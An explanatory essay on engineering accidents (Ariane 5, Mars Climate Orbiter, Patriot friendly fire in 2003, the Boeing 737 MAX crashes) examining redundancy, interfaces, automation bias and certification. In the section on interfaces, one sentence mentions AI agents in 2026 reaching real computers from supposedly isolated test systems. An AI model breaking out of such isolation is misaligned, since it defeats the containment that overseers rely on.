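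A design error in identical software belongs in the last row of the table, because every copy that receives the same input makes the same mistake. Even that row understates the risk for Ariane 5, because the rocket's normal flight path took the value past the limit. Without a change to the software, both units would presumably have failed on every flight.

The shutdown rule made sense only for random failures, such as a damaged chip, where it is reasonable to switch off the faulty unit and use the other one. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that the Ariane programme habitually planned for such failures and assumed that software was correct until shown to be faulty. As a result, the error switched off two healthy units. The Board recommended that sensors never stop sending their best estimates and that engineers turn off the alignment function at lift-off.

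Having two teams write different programs for the two units might not have prevented the failure either. Leveson reports that experiments, including one she ran with John Knight, have shown that separately written programs do not fail independently. Programmers tend to go wrong on the same difficult inputs, even if they make different mistakes. Two teams working from a specification without Ariane 5's trajectory could both have decided that the horizontal bias needed no protection. The additional software that manages the redundancy can also contain errors. In a NASA study of an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control system, all the software problems in flight tests came from this additional software.

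### A factor of 4.45

NASA sent Mars Climate Orbiter to study Martian weather and relay messages from Mars Polar Lander, which followed it. Lockheed Martin Astronautics, a contractor in Denver, built the spacecraft and monitored it in flight. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), NASA's California centre for planetary missions, managed the project and navigated the spacecraft.

The orbiter controlled its orientation with flywheels. The pressure of sunlight on its single solar panel kept turning the spacecraft, and the flywheels spun faster to compensate. Before they reached their limit, small thrusters fired so that the wheels could slow down. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off its path, so the navigators needed to know how strong each push was.

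The navigators got this number from a file that Lockheed Martin's ground software produced after each thruster firing. The file gave the impulse, which is force multiplied by time, in pound-force seconds, but the navigation software read the values as newton-seconds. One pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so if a thruster delivered 44.5 newton-seconds, the file contained the number 10. The navigators' calculation therefore included less than a quarter of each push.

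NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) states that the *interface specification*, which defined the file's contents, required newton-seconds. Leveson notes that a journalist, James Oberg, claimed JPL had never specified the units, but the developers' own account agrees with NASA that they were specified. The developers had adapted the program from an earlier orbiter, Mars Global Surveyor. The original programmers had included the factor of 4.45 in an equation for the thrusters, without an obvious comment. The new orbiter had thrusters of a different size, so the developers replaced the equation with one from the thrusters' manufacturer, which was in pounds, and this removed the conversion. The Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error* gives some support to this account by reporting that all data exchanges for Mars Global Surveyor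 had been in metric units.

According to the developers, an acceptance test then compared the program's output with hand-calculated figures. The hand calculation contained the same units error, so the two agreed. This was also a common-cause failure, because the test was supposed to be an independent check but shared the program's mistake, just as Ariane 5's backup ran the same software as the active unit.

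### How small errors added up

If we ignore gravity, a steady sideways speed error of one centimetre per second would move a spacecraft about 240 kilometres off course in nine months. The orbiter's error grew each time its thrusters fired, and they fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. The navigators were used to Mars Global Surveyor, which had solar panels on both sides, so sunlight twisted it much less. Engineers had planned to turn the new orbiter over once a day to cancel the twisting, but they later decided this was unnecessary, and nobody told the navigators.

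The orbiter arrived about 170 kilometres too low. If the error was roughly proportional to the number of thruster firings, the expected number would have left it only 12 to 17 kilometres too low, and it would probably have survived. The unit error was fatal only in combination with an unrelated change that increased the number of firings.

The navigators could not measure the mistake directly. They tracked the spacecraft by the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows how fast it is moving towards or away from the Earth but not sideways, and the thrusters pushed it mostly sideways.

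### The navigators' doubts

Formatting errors made the thruster files unusable for the first four months of the flight. The navigators learned from the contractor's e-mails when the thrusters had fired, and estimated the effects themselves. They began to use the corrected files in April 1999, and within a week it was apparent that the figures for the thrusters' effect were too low.

They discussed this by e-mail and did not file a report in JPL's formal anomaly system, which would have tracked the problem until somebody resolved it. NASA's board found that some members of the team did not know what the system was for. The navigators had joined shortly before launch, had not attended the main design reviews, and were handling three Mars missions at once. The spacecraft was also calculating its own velocity changes, in the correct units, and sending them to Earth. An early comparison might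 have revealed the error, but the navigators did not learn that these data existed until long after launch.

On 15 September the orbiter made its last planned course correction, meant to bring it within 226 kilometres of the surface. Over the following week the navigators' estimates fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and about an hour before arrival to as little as 110. The spacecraft could survive an approach as low as about 80 kilometres. The team discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the path, but nobody had finished the procedures or tests for it, and the automatic sequence for entering orbit left no time. A delay could also have made the orbiter late to serve as a relay for Mars Polar Lander. Later calculations with the correct units put the closest approach at 57 kilometres.

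On 27 September, four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the velocity changes, and the factor of 4.45 was discovered two days later. They had stronger reasons to look by then, but such a quick discovery suggests that the problem was not very hard to solve once both groups were working on it.

The board named the wrong units as the single "root cause" and listed eight contributing causes, from poor communication to inadequate testing. NASA's rules required this choice because they defined a root cause as the first act or omission in the chain that somebody could have controlled. Tom Gavin of JPL disagreed about the emphasis, saying that people make errors and that the real problem was the failure to examine the whole process from end to end and catch this error (quoted in NASA's *Lost In Translation*, 2009). In its second report on the loss, NASA (2000)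 also criticised the "Faster, Better, Cheaper" policy, under which the Mars programme had accepted large cuts in money and staff without enough discipline to control the added risk.

### Two kinds of interface

Engineers could repair the link between Ariane 5's guidance unit and its main computer by technical means. Leveson recommends designing error messages so that no receiver can confuse them with critical data. The main computer could also have rejected physically impossible readings. These measures would remove the fault in the link, but they would not have saved this rocket, which had no guidance left once both units were off.

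The interface between Lockheed Martin and JPL consisted of a file, a specification and the people at each end. The specification was correct, but it could only help if a programmer read it, a tester compared the output with it, and a navigator who saw strange numbers knew whom to ask. Labelling each number with its unit might have helped, although a programmer working from old code could have copied the label "newton-seconds" without converting the numbers. When two organisations share an assumption, each can also easily leave the other to check it, as happened with the isolation of the AI test systems from which agents reached real computers in 2026.

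Ariane 5 also had a problem between organisations, because its partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification. The supplier followed that specification, including the requirement to shut down the processor after an error. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board asked for clearer authority and simpler interfaces among the partners, but its report contains almost nothing else about how they worked together.

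## Patriot missile batteries that fired on friendly aircraft, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen, and an American fighter fired on a Patriot battery. The Patriot crews were there to stop their system from firing at the wrong target, but they had about a minute to do it.

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Each battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. In Iraq, the batteries had orders to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general task of engaging aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, called their missile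 defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of these engagements succeeded and one probably did.

### From radar track to launch

A Patriot engagement has five main steps:

1. The radar detects an object and follows it, which produces a *track*.
2. The computer compares the track's flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria and classifies it, for example as an anti-radiation missile.
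3. The battery sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that equipment on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The lack of an answer also counts towards a hostile classification.
4. The crew add what they know from other sources and apply the rules of engagement.
5. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort the missile in flight.

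John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost no friendly aircraft fly there, but the Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where the computer can more easily misclassify a track. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. This changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came out of the war confident in the automatic mode and then reduced its crews' training and experience.

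### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, Kuwait time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The aircraft did not answer the identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The crew fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, lists eight contributory factors. One was the Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which covered the many types in use worldwide and were so broad that an aircraft coming in to land could match them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

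The Tornado's IFF equipment also had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, which the cockpit may not have displayed. Ground crew had tested the equipment before the flight, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The crew had procedures for returning without IFF, but could follow them only if they knew it had failed. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted IFF code, was working, but the battery could not use Mode 1, a simpler code that all coalition aircraft shared, because nobody had loaded the codes. Mode 1 might not have saved the Tornado, since a power failure could have disabled both modes on the aircraft.

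The battery also had poor communications because its equipment was still on its way from the United States. It reached its battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if it had seen a wider picture of the airspace. The poor connection may also have kept the battery from receiving the Mode 1 codes.

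The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

These weaknesses were linked, because the computer had already used the missing answer to choose the missile symbol. The crew may have seen the symbol and the unanswered query as two separate pieces of evidence. One broken device on the aircraft helped to produce both, since a Mode 4 answer would have prevented the classification.

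According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed IFF equipment and found that the Patriot crew had followed procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but counted the rules themselves among the causes. The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". If the equipment had been the only cause, the remedy would have been to repair Tornados and leave the batteries' criteria unchanged.

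### The F/A-18 and the F-16

After the loss of the Tornado, batteries began keeping their launchers on standby. This let the computer stay in automatic mode without firing and let commanders take a second look at a target before making a launcher ready.

In April, interference between radio signals produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at a battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either didn't know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor switched on its seeker as it approached the false target and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The Register (2004) reported that the pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty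 Hawk.

The standby rule was a reasonable precaution, but it meant that the ordinary order to go to "ready" would also make a battery fire if it was in automatic mode with a target on its screen.

The Defense Science Board named the poor performance of Mode 4 IFF as the first shortfall behind the incidents. Mode 4 had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Poor IFF performance explains much of the Tornado case, but if Hawley's account is right, better IFF would not have prevented the launch that killed White, because there was no aircraft at the false track to answer an IFF query. The board warned that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes, and its full report is classified.

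In the other incident, the pilot of an American F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system and fired on it. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, the Patriot had mistakenly tracked the fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

### Why a rare error produced frequent false alarms

The proportion of friendly to hostile objects in the sky, the *base rate*, strongly affects how far a crew should trust an alarm. Suppose that 1,000 friendly aircraft fly past for every hostile missile, and that the computer recognises every missile but mistakes 0.1% of the aircraft for one. It then produces

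1,000 × 0.001 = 1 false alarm

for each true alarm. The computer is right about 99.9% of aircraft, but only half of its alarms are real. In general, if there are *N* friendly aircraft per missile and the computer misclassifies a share *f* of them, the share of alarms that are real is 1/(1 + *Nf*). The table keeps *f* at 0.1% and changes only the traffic.

| Friendly aircraft per hostile missile | Share of alarms that are real |
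|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 20% |

The first rows resemble a heavy missile attack. The Defense Science Board said the Patriot's largely automatic operation was suited to such attacks. The last row is close to the actual war, in which coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights and the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio the board rounded to 4,000 to 1.

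An error rate of 0.1% per flight would have meant about 41 false alarms, and the real rate must have been far lower. Two aircraft were lost in 41,000 flights, or about 0.005%, although nobody has published the number of false alarms on which crews held their fire. Even so, two of the Patriots' eleven engagements in the war hit friendly aircraft. The base rate for anti-radiation missiles may have been even lower. Neither the British nor the American public summary mentions a real one fired at a Patriot battery, and if none was, every alarm for one was false.

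A crew who knew that half their alarms were false might still fire, because a real anti-radiation missile could kill them if they ignored it. The calculation is a better argument for looking for more evidence in the time available than for holding fire. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, but few other sources to consult.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to give a computer's output more weight than it deserves, by acting on it without checking or by discounting information that contradicts it. Hawley uses the related term "automation misuse" for unwarranted trust in and reliance on automation. The Army identified this misuse as a major contributor to the shootdowns, and Hawley agrees.

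It is harder to show that bias affected the decision to shoot down the Tornado. The crew trusted the display, but that was bias only if they trusted it more than their evidence justified, and they had almost no evidence against it. The aircraft had not answered, they could not see the wider air picture, and their instructors had taught them to believe the computer. A careful person with the same information and training might also have fired. To establish bias, we would need to know whether crews ignored evidence against the display when they had it, and the published accounts don't include that information.

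In the F/A-18 case, the director had not intended to launch anything. He misunderstood what the automation would do with his order, which is different from trusting its judgement too much. The case is therefore weaker evidence of overtrust than it first appears, even though an Army board decided that there had been enough information to abort the missile after launch.

The evidence of misplaced trust is stronger for the Army as an organisation. It had reports of near misses from 1991, similar incidents in later tests, and a 1992 paper in which Hawley warned against this use of automation, but it kept teaching crews to trust the system without question. Hawley is not a neutral witness, since the accidents vindicated him, but a senior specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that his paper had predicted everything that happened.

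### Whether a crew could do the job

The Army board thought the tactical director had made an error and recommended a formal reprimand for failing to stop the engagement. The board had some grounds for this, since he held a command position, gave the order, and was responsible for knowing which mode the batteries were in. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could also have waited a little longer, although neither inquiry blamed them for firing.

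Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted and a clear example of hindsight bias. In his view, the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, and the task was unreasonable. Operators had to stay alert through long uneventful periods, then understand an unfamiliar situation and overrule the computer within a minute. In automatic mode, the Patriot gave them few chances to influence its decisions. He argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, however it is officially described.

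*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of four military cases, puts more of the blame on what happened before the system reached the crews. It lists the Patriot shootdowns among accidents that flaws in acquisition and software development contributed to. Hawley partly agrees, saying that the Pentagon usually settles a system's requirements early and leaves most of the serious testing until there is little time or money for a redesign.

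The evidence favours Hawley's reading, though not conclusively. Two groups made fatal mistakes in different ways within a few weeks, and he reports that similar incidents still occurred in later operational tests. The other batteries hit no friendly aircraft, which might show that better crews could cope, but they may never have faced such a convincing false alarm. Hawley does not consider the task hopeless, and recommends longer training on difficult cases and keeping crews in the job long enough to learn when the computer is likely to be wrong.

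The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training. More control would help against single doubtful tracks, but a crew approving every shot could not keep up with a large missile attack. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get outside permission, so the withdrawal effectively took the Patriots out of the war, though no more ballistic missiles came. The Army later added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but did not lengthen training much.

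### American policy on human judgement

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further human action. The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that the latest revision dated from January 2023.

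The Department of Defense's 2023 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) explains that people who use these weapons must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

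The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would arguably have met these requirements, since people decided to fire and followed their rules of engagement. Hawley makes a similar complaint about the older requirement of "positive human control" over air and missile defences. He writes that nobody had clearly defined it, and that officials considered it met even if that meant little more than having someone at the controls.

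On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending and criticized the use of competing definitions of "autonomous weapons". It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline.

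The Pentagon wants to field such weapons faster. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports plans for a new command for unmanned weapons to begin operating by October 2027. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a congressional audit of ten AI projects. Officials on four projects said their requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.

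A week after the presidential memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how he would limit the risks if a rapid revision shortened testing or left commanders less able to use their judgement. The Patriot's history supports his concern about testing. Hawley found that mistakes like those of 2003 reappeared especially when a test departed from its script and the operators faced situations they had not trained for.

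## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019

In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within minutes of take-off, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases a sensor gave a false reading, and a flight-control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to an MCAS fault within about four seconds, although most pilots did not know that MCAS existed. By comparison, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to overrule their computer.

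### What MCAS sensed and moved

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first 737 in 1967, and the MAX is the twelfth model derived from it. Boeing gave it larger, more efficient engines to compete with a new Airbus. Early tests showed that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was flying at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings stall and lose lift. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from NASA, the FAA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded that without some correction the aircraft might not have met the FAA's handling rules.

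Boeing made some aerodynamic changes and added MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots raise or lower the nose with the elevator, a hinged flap on the stabiliser that they move with the control column. They can also *trim* the aircraft by tilting the whole stabiliser, so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing the column. MCAS tilted the stabiliser in the nose-down direction to change how heavy the column felt. According to the review, this was a new use of the stabiliser, and a closer examination would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator.

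MCAS became active when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the angle of attack was above a threshold. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but MCAS relied on only one. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabilizer movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still too high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

Boeing first intended MCAS for tight turns at high speed. In March 2016, after flight tests had shown unacceptable behaviour near a stall, Boeing extended it to low speeds. A slower airflow pushes less hard on the stabiliser, so MCAS had to tilt it further to have the same effect. Sources usually give the largest movement in one activation as about 0.6 degrees before the change and 2.5 degrees after it. The second figure fits the flight recordings, in which MCAS ran for 9 or 10 seconds at a time. At its rate of 0.27 degrees per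 second, that is 2.4 to 2.7 degrees.

### Lion Air flight 610

*KNKT Reveals Factors Contributing to Lion Air Crash* (Nuralam, 2019) reports that speed and altitude warnings appeared on the Lion Air aircraft on 26 October 2018. Two days later a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor with a used one that a Florida company had rebuilt. The replacement was miscalibrated and read about 20 degrees higher than the sensor on the right. The mechanic supplied photographs of the repair, but investigators found that the photographs showed a different aircraft.

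On the next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's *stick shaker*, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, ran from take-off to landing. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began to push the nose down, and the crew kept trimming it back up. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, credits a third pilot travelling in the cockpit with recognising the problem. The captain turned off the power to the stabiliser's motor with two cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he turned it off again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

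After landing, the captain reported the speed and altitude warnings and a warning light, but did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches. So the next crew did not know that the stabiliser had moved by itself or how the previous crew had stopped it.

The aircraft took off again on the morning of 29 October. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the flight recorder data. The stick shaker started during take-off, and the left and right instruments showed different speeds and altitudes, so the crew asked air traffic control for both. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew trimmed it up, and five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again.

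The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes. This stopped MCAS, but they probably had no way of knowing why. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. They countered it each time, but the last few corrections were too small, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

A working AOA DISAGREE alert might have helped. Boeing had certified this message to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed, but it did not work on most 737 MAX aircraft because the software enabled it only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge. The House committee found that Boeing knew this and kept delivering the aircraft without telling the FAA or pilots. In the air, the message would have been one of several warnings and would not have referred to the stabiliser. It might have been more useful on the ground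 in Jakarta, where it would have directed mechanics to the newly replaced sensor.

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On 7 November 2018, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual. The addition described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and gave pilots instructions to set the cutout switches to off and leave them there for the rest of the flight.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. Shortly after take-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right sensor's. The captain's stick shaker started, and the left and right instruments disagreed. After the flaps came up, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain corrected part of this, and MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after he stopped trimming. He fully reversed the second movement, but not the rest of the first.

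The pilots discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, as the FAA had instructed. This stopped MCAS but also turned off the electric trim while the nose was still too low. The pilots had to keep pulling on the column and could trim only by turning a wheel by hand. The Joint Authorities Technical Review explained that the wheel gets harder to turn as speed and the trim error increase. It asked the FAA to check whether the written procedure sufficiently emphasized restoring the trim electrically before using the switches.

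About 32 seconds before impact, the stabiliser responded to two brief electric trim commands, which suggests the pilots had turned its power back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the pilots did not recover. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

### The four-second assumption

Aircraft makers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and a worse rating brings stricter requirements. Boeing rated the possibility of MCAS wrongly moving the stabiliser to its limit as "major" in normal flight. A major failure should be rare, and it may make the aircraft harder to control or increase the crew's workload.

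The rating depended on four assumptions: that pilots would easily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, that this would take no exceptional skill or strength, that they would immediately trim away the extra force on the column, and that they would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised. The NTSB notes that Boeing used these assumptions for all its models and that they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

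The FAA's guidance often allowed one second to recognise a failure and three more to react. In four seconds, MCAS could move the stabiliser by

4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees,

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. After ten seconds, MCAS would have completed its whole movement.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the four-second response time. The guidance was for test pilots, who know which failure is coming and how to respond, while airline pilots on an ordinary flight do not expect a failure. In a NASA experiment, working airline pilots took much longer to respond, even to events they expected. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA about this test,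 and the rules did not require it to.

For the tests behind the hazard rating, Boeing moved the stabiliser in a simulator at the rate and for the time that MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column get heavier. The tests did not simulate a fault that would cause this movement, so the pilots did not face the fault's other effects. A false angle-of-attack reading, for example, would also have triggered the stick shaker and the speed and altitude warnings, and the pilots would have had to choose between several checklists.

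Boeing also decided that repeated activations were no worse than a single one, because pilots would restore the trim after each. If MCAS moves the stabiliser by *m* degrees and the pilot reverses *r* degrees, the error after *n* rounds is

*n*(*m* − *r*).

If the pilot completely reverses every MCAS movement, no error accumulates in the stabilizer's position. But if MCAS moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees each time and a distracted pilot reverses only 2 degrees, the error after five rounds is 2.5 degrees, the same as after one activation with no correction.

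Another Boeing analysis covered combinations of failures across the aircraft. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it included only the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. The engineers had already rated this catastrophic, so they did not update the analysis when they added MCAS. But the failure of one sensor is more likely than the failure of both, and with MCAS installed it could also be fatal.

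For conditions outside normal flight, Boeing rated a false activation as "hazardous", which limited its probability to one in ten million. The analysts assumed a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in such conditions and multiplied this by the chance of a system failure. The system could therefore meet the target even if it failed once in 10,000 cases:

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000.

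The review objected that the FAA's guidance gives the figure of 1 in 1,000 for choosing flight tests, and that manufacturers do not normally use that figure to show that a system is reliable enough.

These choices reinforced each other. Boeing expected pilots to cope with the failure, so it gave the failure a mild rating and therefore saw no need for a second sensor. But with only one sensor, a single fault could start MCAS and set off the warnings that made it harder for pilots to cope. According to the review, Boeing had used its hazard analyses mainly to document a finished design, when it should have used them to shape the design.

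### What the approval process left out

When a manufacturer changes an approved aircraft, FAA rules let it keep the existing approval for parts that the change does not affect. This saves a lot of repeated work, and a part with decades of safe service may well be safer than a new one. For the 737 MAX, the regulator therefore concentrated on the changes and the areas they affected. Boeing had not changed the angle-of-attack sensors and MCAS did not affect them, so the process did not cover how the sensors affected MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the process also cover "areas affecting a change".

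In its submissions, Boeing treated each change and each rule separately. It did not identify MCAS as subject to a newer rule on whether crews can safely use their equipment, so nobody tested MCAS against that rule. Boeing also obtained exceptions to the latest rule on cockpit alerts, partly on the grounds that a difference from the previous 737 might confuse pilots. It expected pilots to have flown that model, but some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and some pilots, including the first officer of flight 302, went straight to the MAX.

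The safety assessment also did not keep up with changes to the software. It covered version C of MCAS, which worked only at high speed. Version D extended MCAS to low speeds, and Boeing delivered the aircraft with version E. The review found no documented safety analysis of MCAS after version C, although the NTSB reports that pilots had re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator and left its rating unchanged. Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker based on the Boeing 767 already had a function of that name. As with Ariane 5's alignment function, the earlier use of MCAS was little evidence of how it would behave in the new conditions.

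The FAA had also delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. Most aviation authorities delegate this way because manufacturers have expertise that a regulator cannot easily match. The FAA at first let Boeing accept about 40% of the certification plans and later handed over more, including safety documents related to MCAS. The Boeing unit that did this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers.

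According to the review, the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work, though the review did not object to delegation itself. Boeing had briefed some FAA staff, but the description of MCAS was scattered over several documents, and the certification plans did not mention its extension to low speeds. Boeing also removed MCAS from a draft of the pilots' manual, so the FAA board that decided on training was not fully aware of the system.

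The House committee describes this as concealment. It cites a 2013 e-mail about a plan to present MCAS as part of an older trim function, which would avoid stricter certification and additional training. One of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA agreed to the plan. In 2016 another representative raised concerns inside the company about repeated activations and false sensor readings, but did not report them to the FAA. The review found signs of undue pressure on these representatives, who also had to try to settle questions within Boeing before contacting the FAA's experts.

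According to the review, more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. This is plausible, since one outsider asking what happens when the sensor fails might have been enough. But the assumption about pilots' reactions came from FAA guidance, so the agency's engineers might have accepted it too.

### Compliance and pilot skill

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. The committee took this as evidence against the regulations, because a compliant model had crashed twice in less than five months. The review agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules in treating the 737 MAX as a changed design, but it doubted whether the aircraft met several other requirements.

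Others put more of the blame on the pilots. Lion Air had a poor safety record and a reputation among some observers for hiring inexperienced pilots. But the captain of flight 610 had more than 5,100 hours on 737s and his first officer more than 4,200. The captain of flight 302 had over 5,500 hours on 737s, while his first officer had only 207. Daniel Carey, head of the American Airlines pilots' union, told Congress it was presumptuous to claim that US-trained pilots would have avoided the accidents.

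The Indonesian report on the Lion Air Flight 610 crash listed nine contributing factors. Antara's *Benang kusut penyebab jatuhnya Lion Air JT 610* reports that the first was a set of assumptions about pilots' reactions, which followed accepted references but proved wrong. Soerjanto Tjahjono, who chaired Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, said the crash might not have happened if any one of the nine had been absent. Euronews (2019) summarises the causes as a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems.

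The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gave one probable cause, which Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302* quotes as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a false sensor reading. The NTSB had asked the Bureau to add the crew's handling of the emergency. When the Bureau left the NTSB's comments out of its report, the NTSB published them itself, which NTSB (2022) calls an unusual step. French investigators also published comments. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance had played an even greater role than the design.

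The Bureau belonged to Ethiopia's transport ministry, and the government owned the airline. The NTSB represented the country that had built and certified the aircraft, but its 2019 report had criticised Boeing's assumptions and the FAA's guidance, so it is hard to accuse the agency of protecting either. The NTSB's objection also follows from that report, because designers cannot make better assumptions about pilots unless investigators find out what pilots did and why. The crew of flight 302 flew four months after the FAA's warning and apparently used the recommended switches, but the aircraft still crashed.

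Three crews met this fault, and only one, on an earlier Lion Air flight, landed safely, with a third pilot helping them. A more skilful or better-informed crew might therefore have saved either of the aircraft that crashed. Three flights are too few to calculate a success rate, but they are enough to reject the assumption that any trained crew would respond correctly within seconds.

### Changes since the crashes

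FAA (2022) lists three problems with MCAS itself: its reliance on one angle-of-attack sensor, its repeated commands, and how far it could move the stabiliser. Boeing changed all three. The new version activates only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and cannot move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the control column.

Two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which of them is wrong, so the safe response is for MCAS to do nothing. This works because the 737 MAX can fly without MCAS, whereas Ariane 5 could not fly without its guidance units. Boeing had rated the loss of MCAS as a "minor" failure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review was less sure and asked the FAA to examine how the aircraft stalls without aids such as MCAS.

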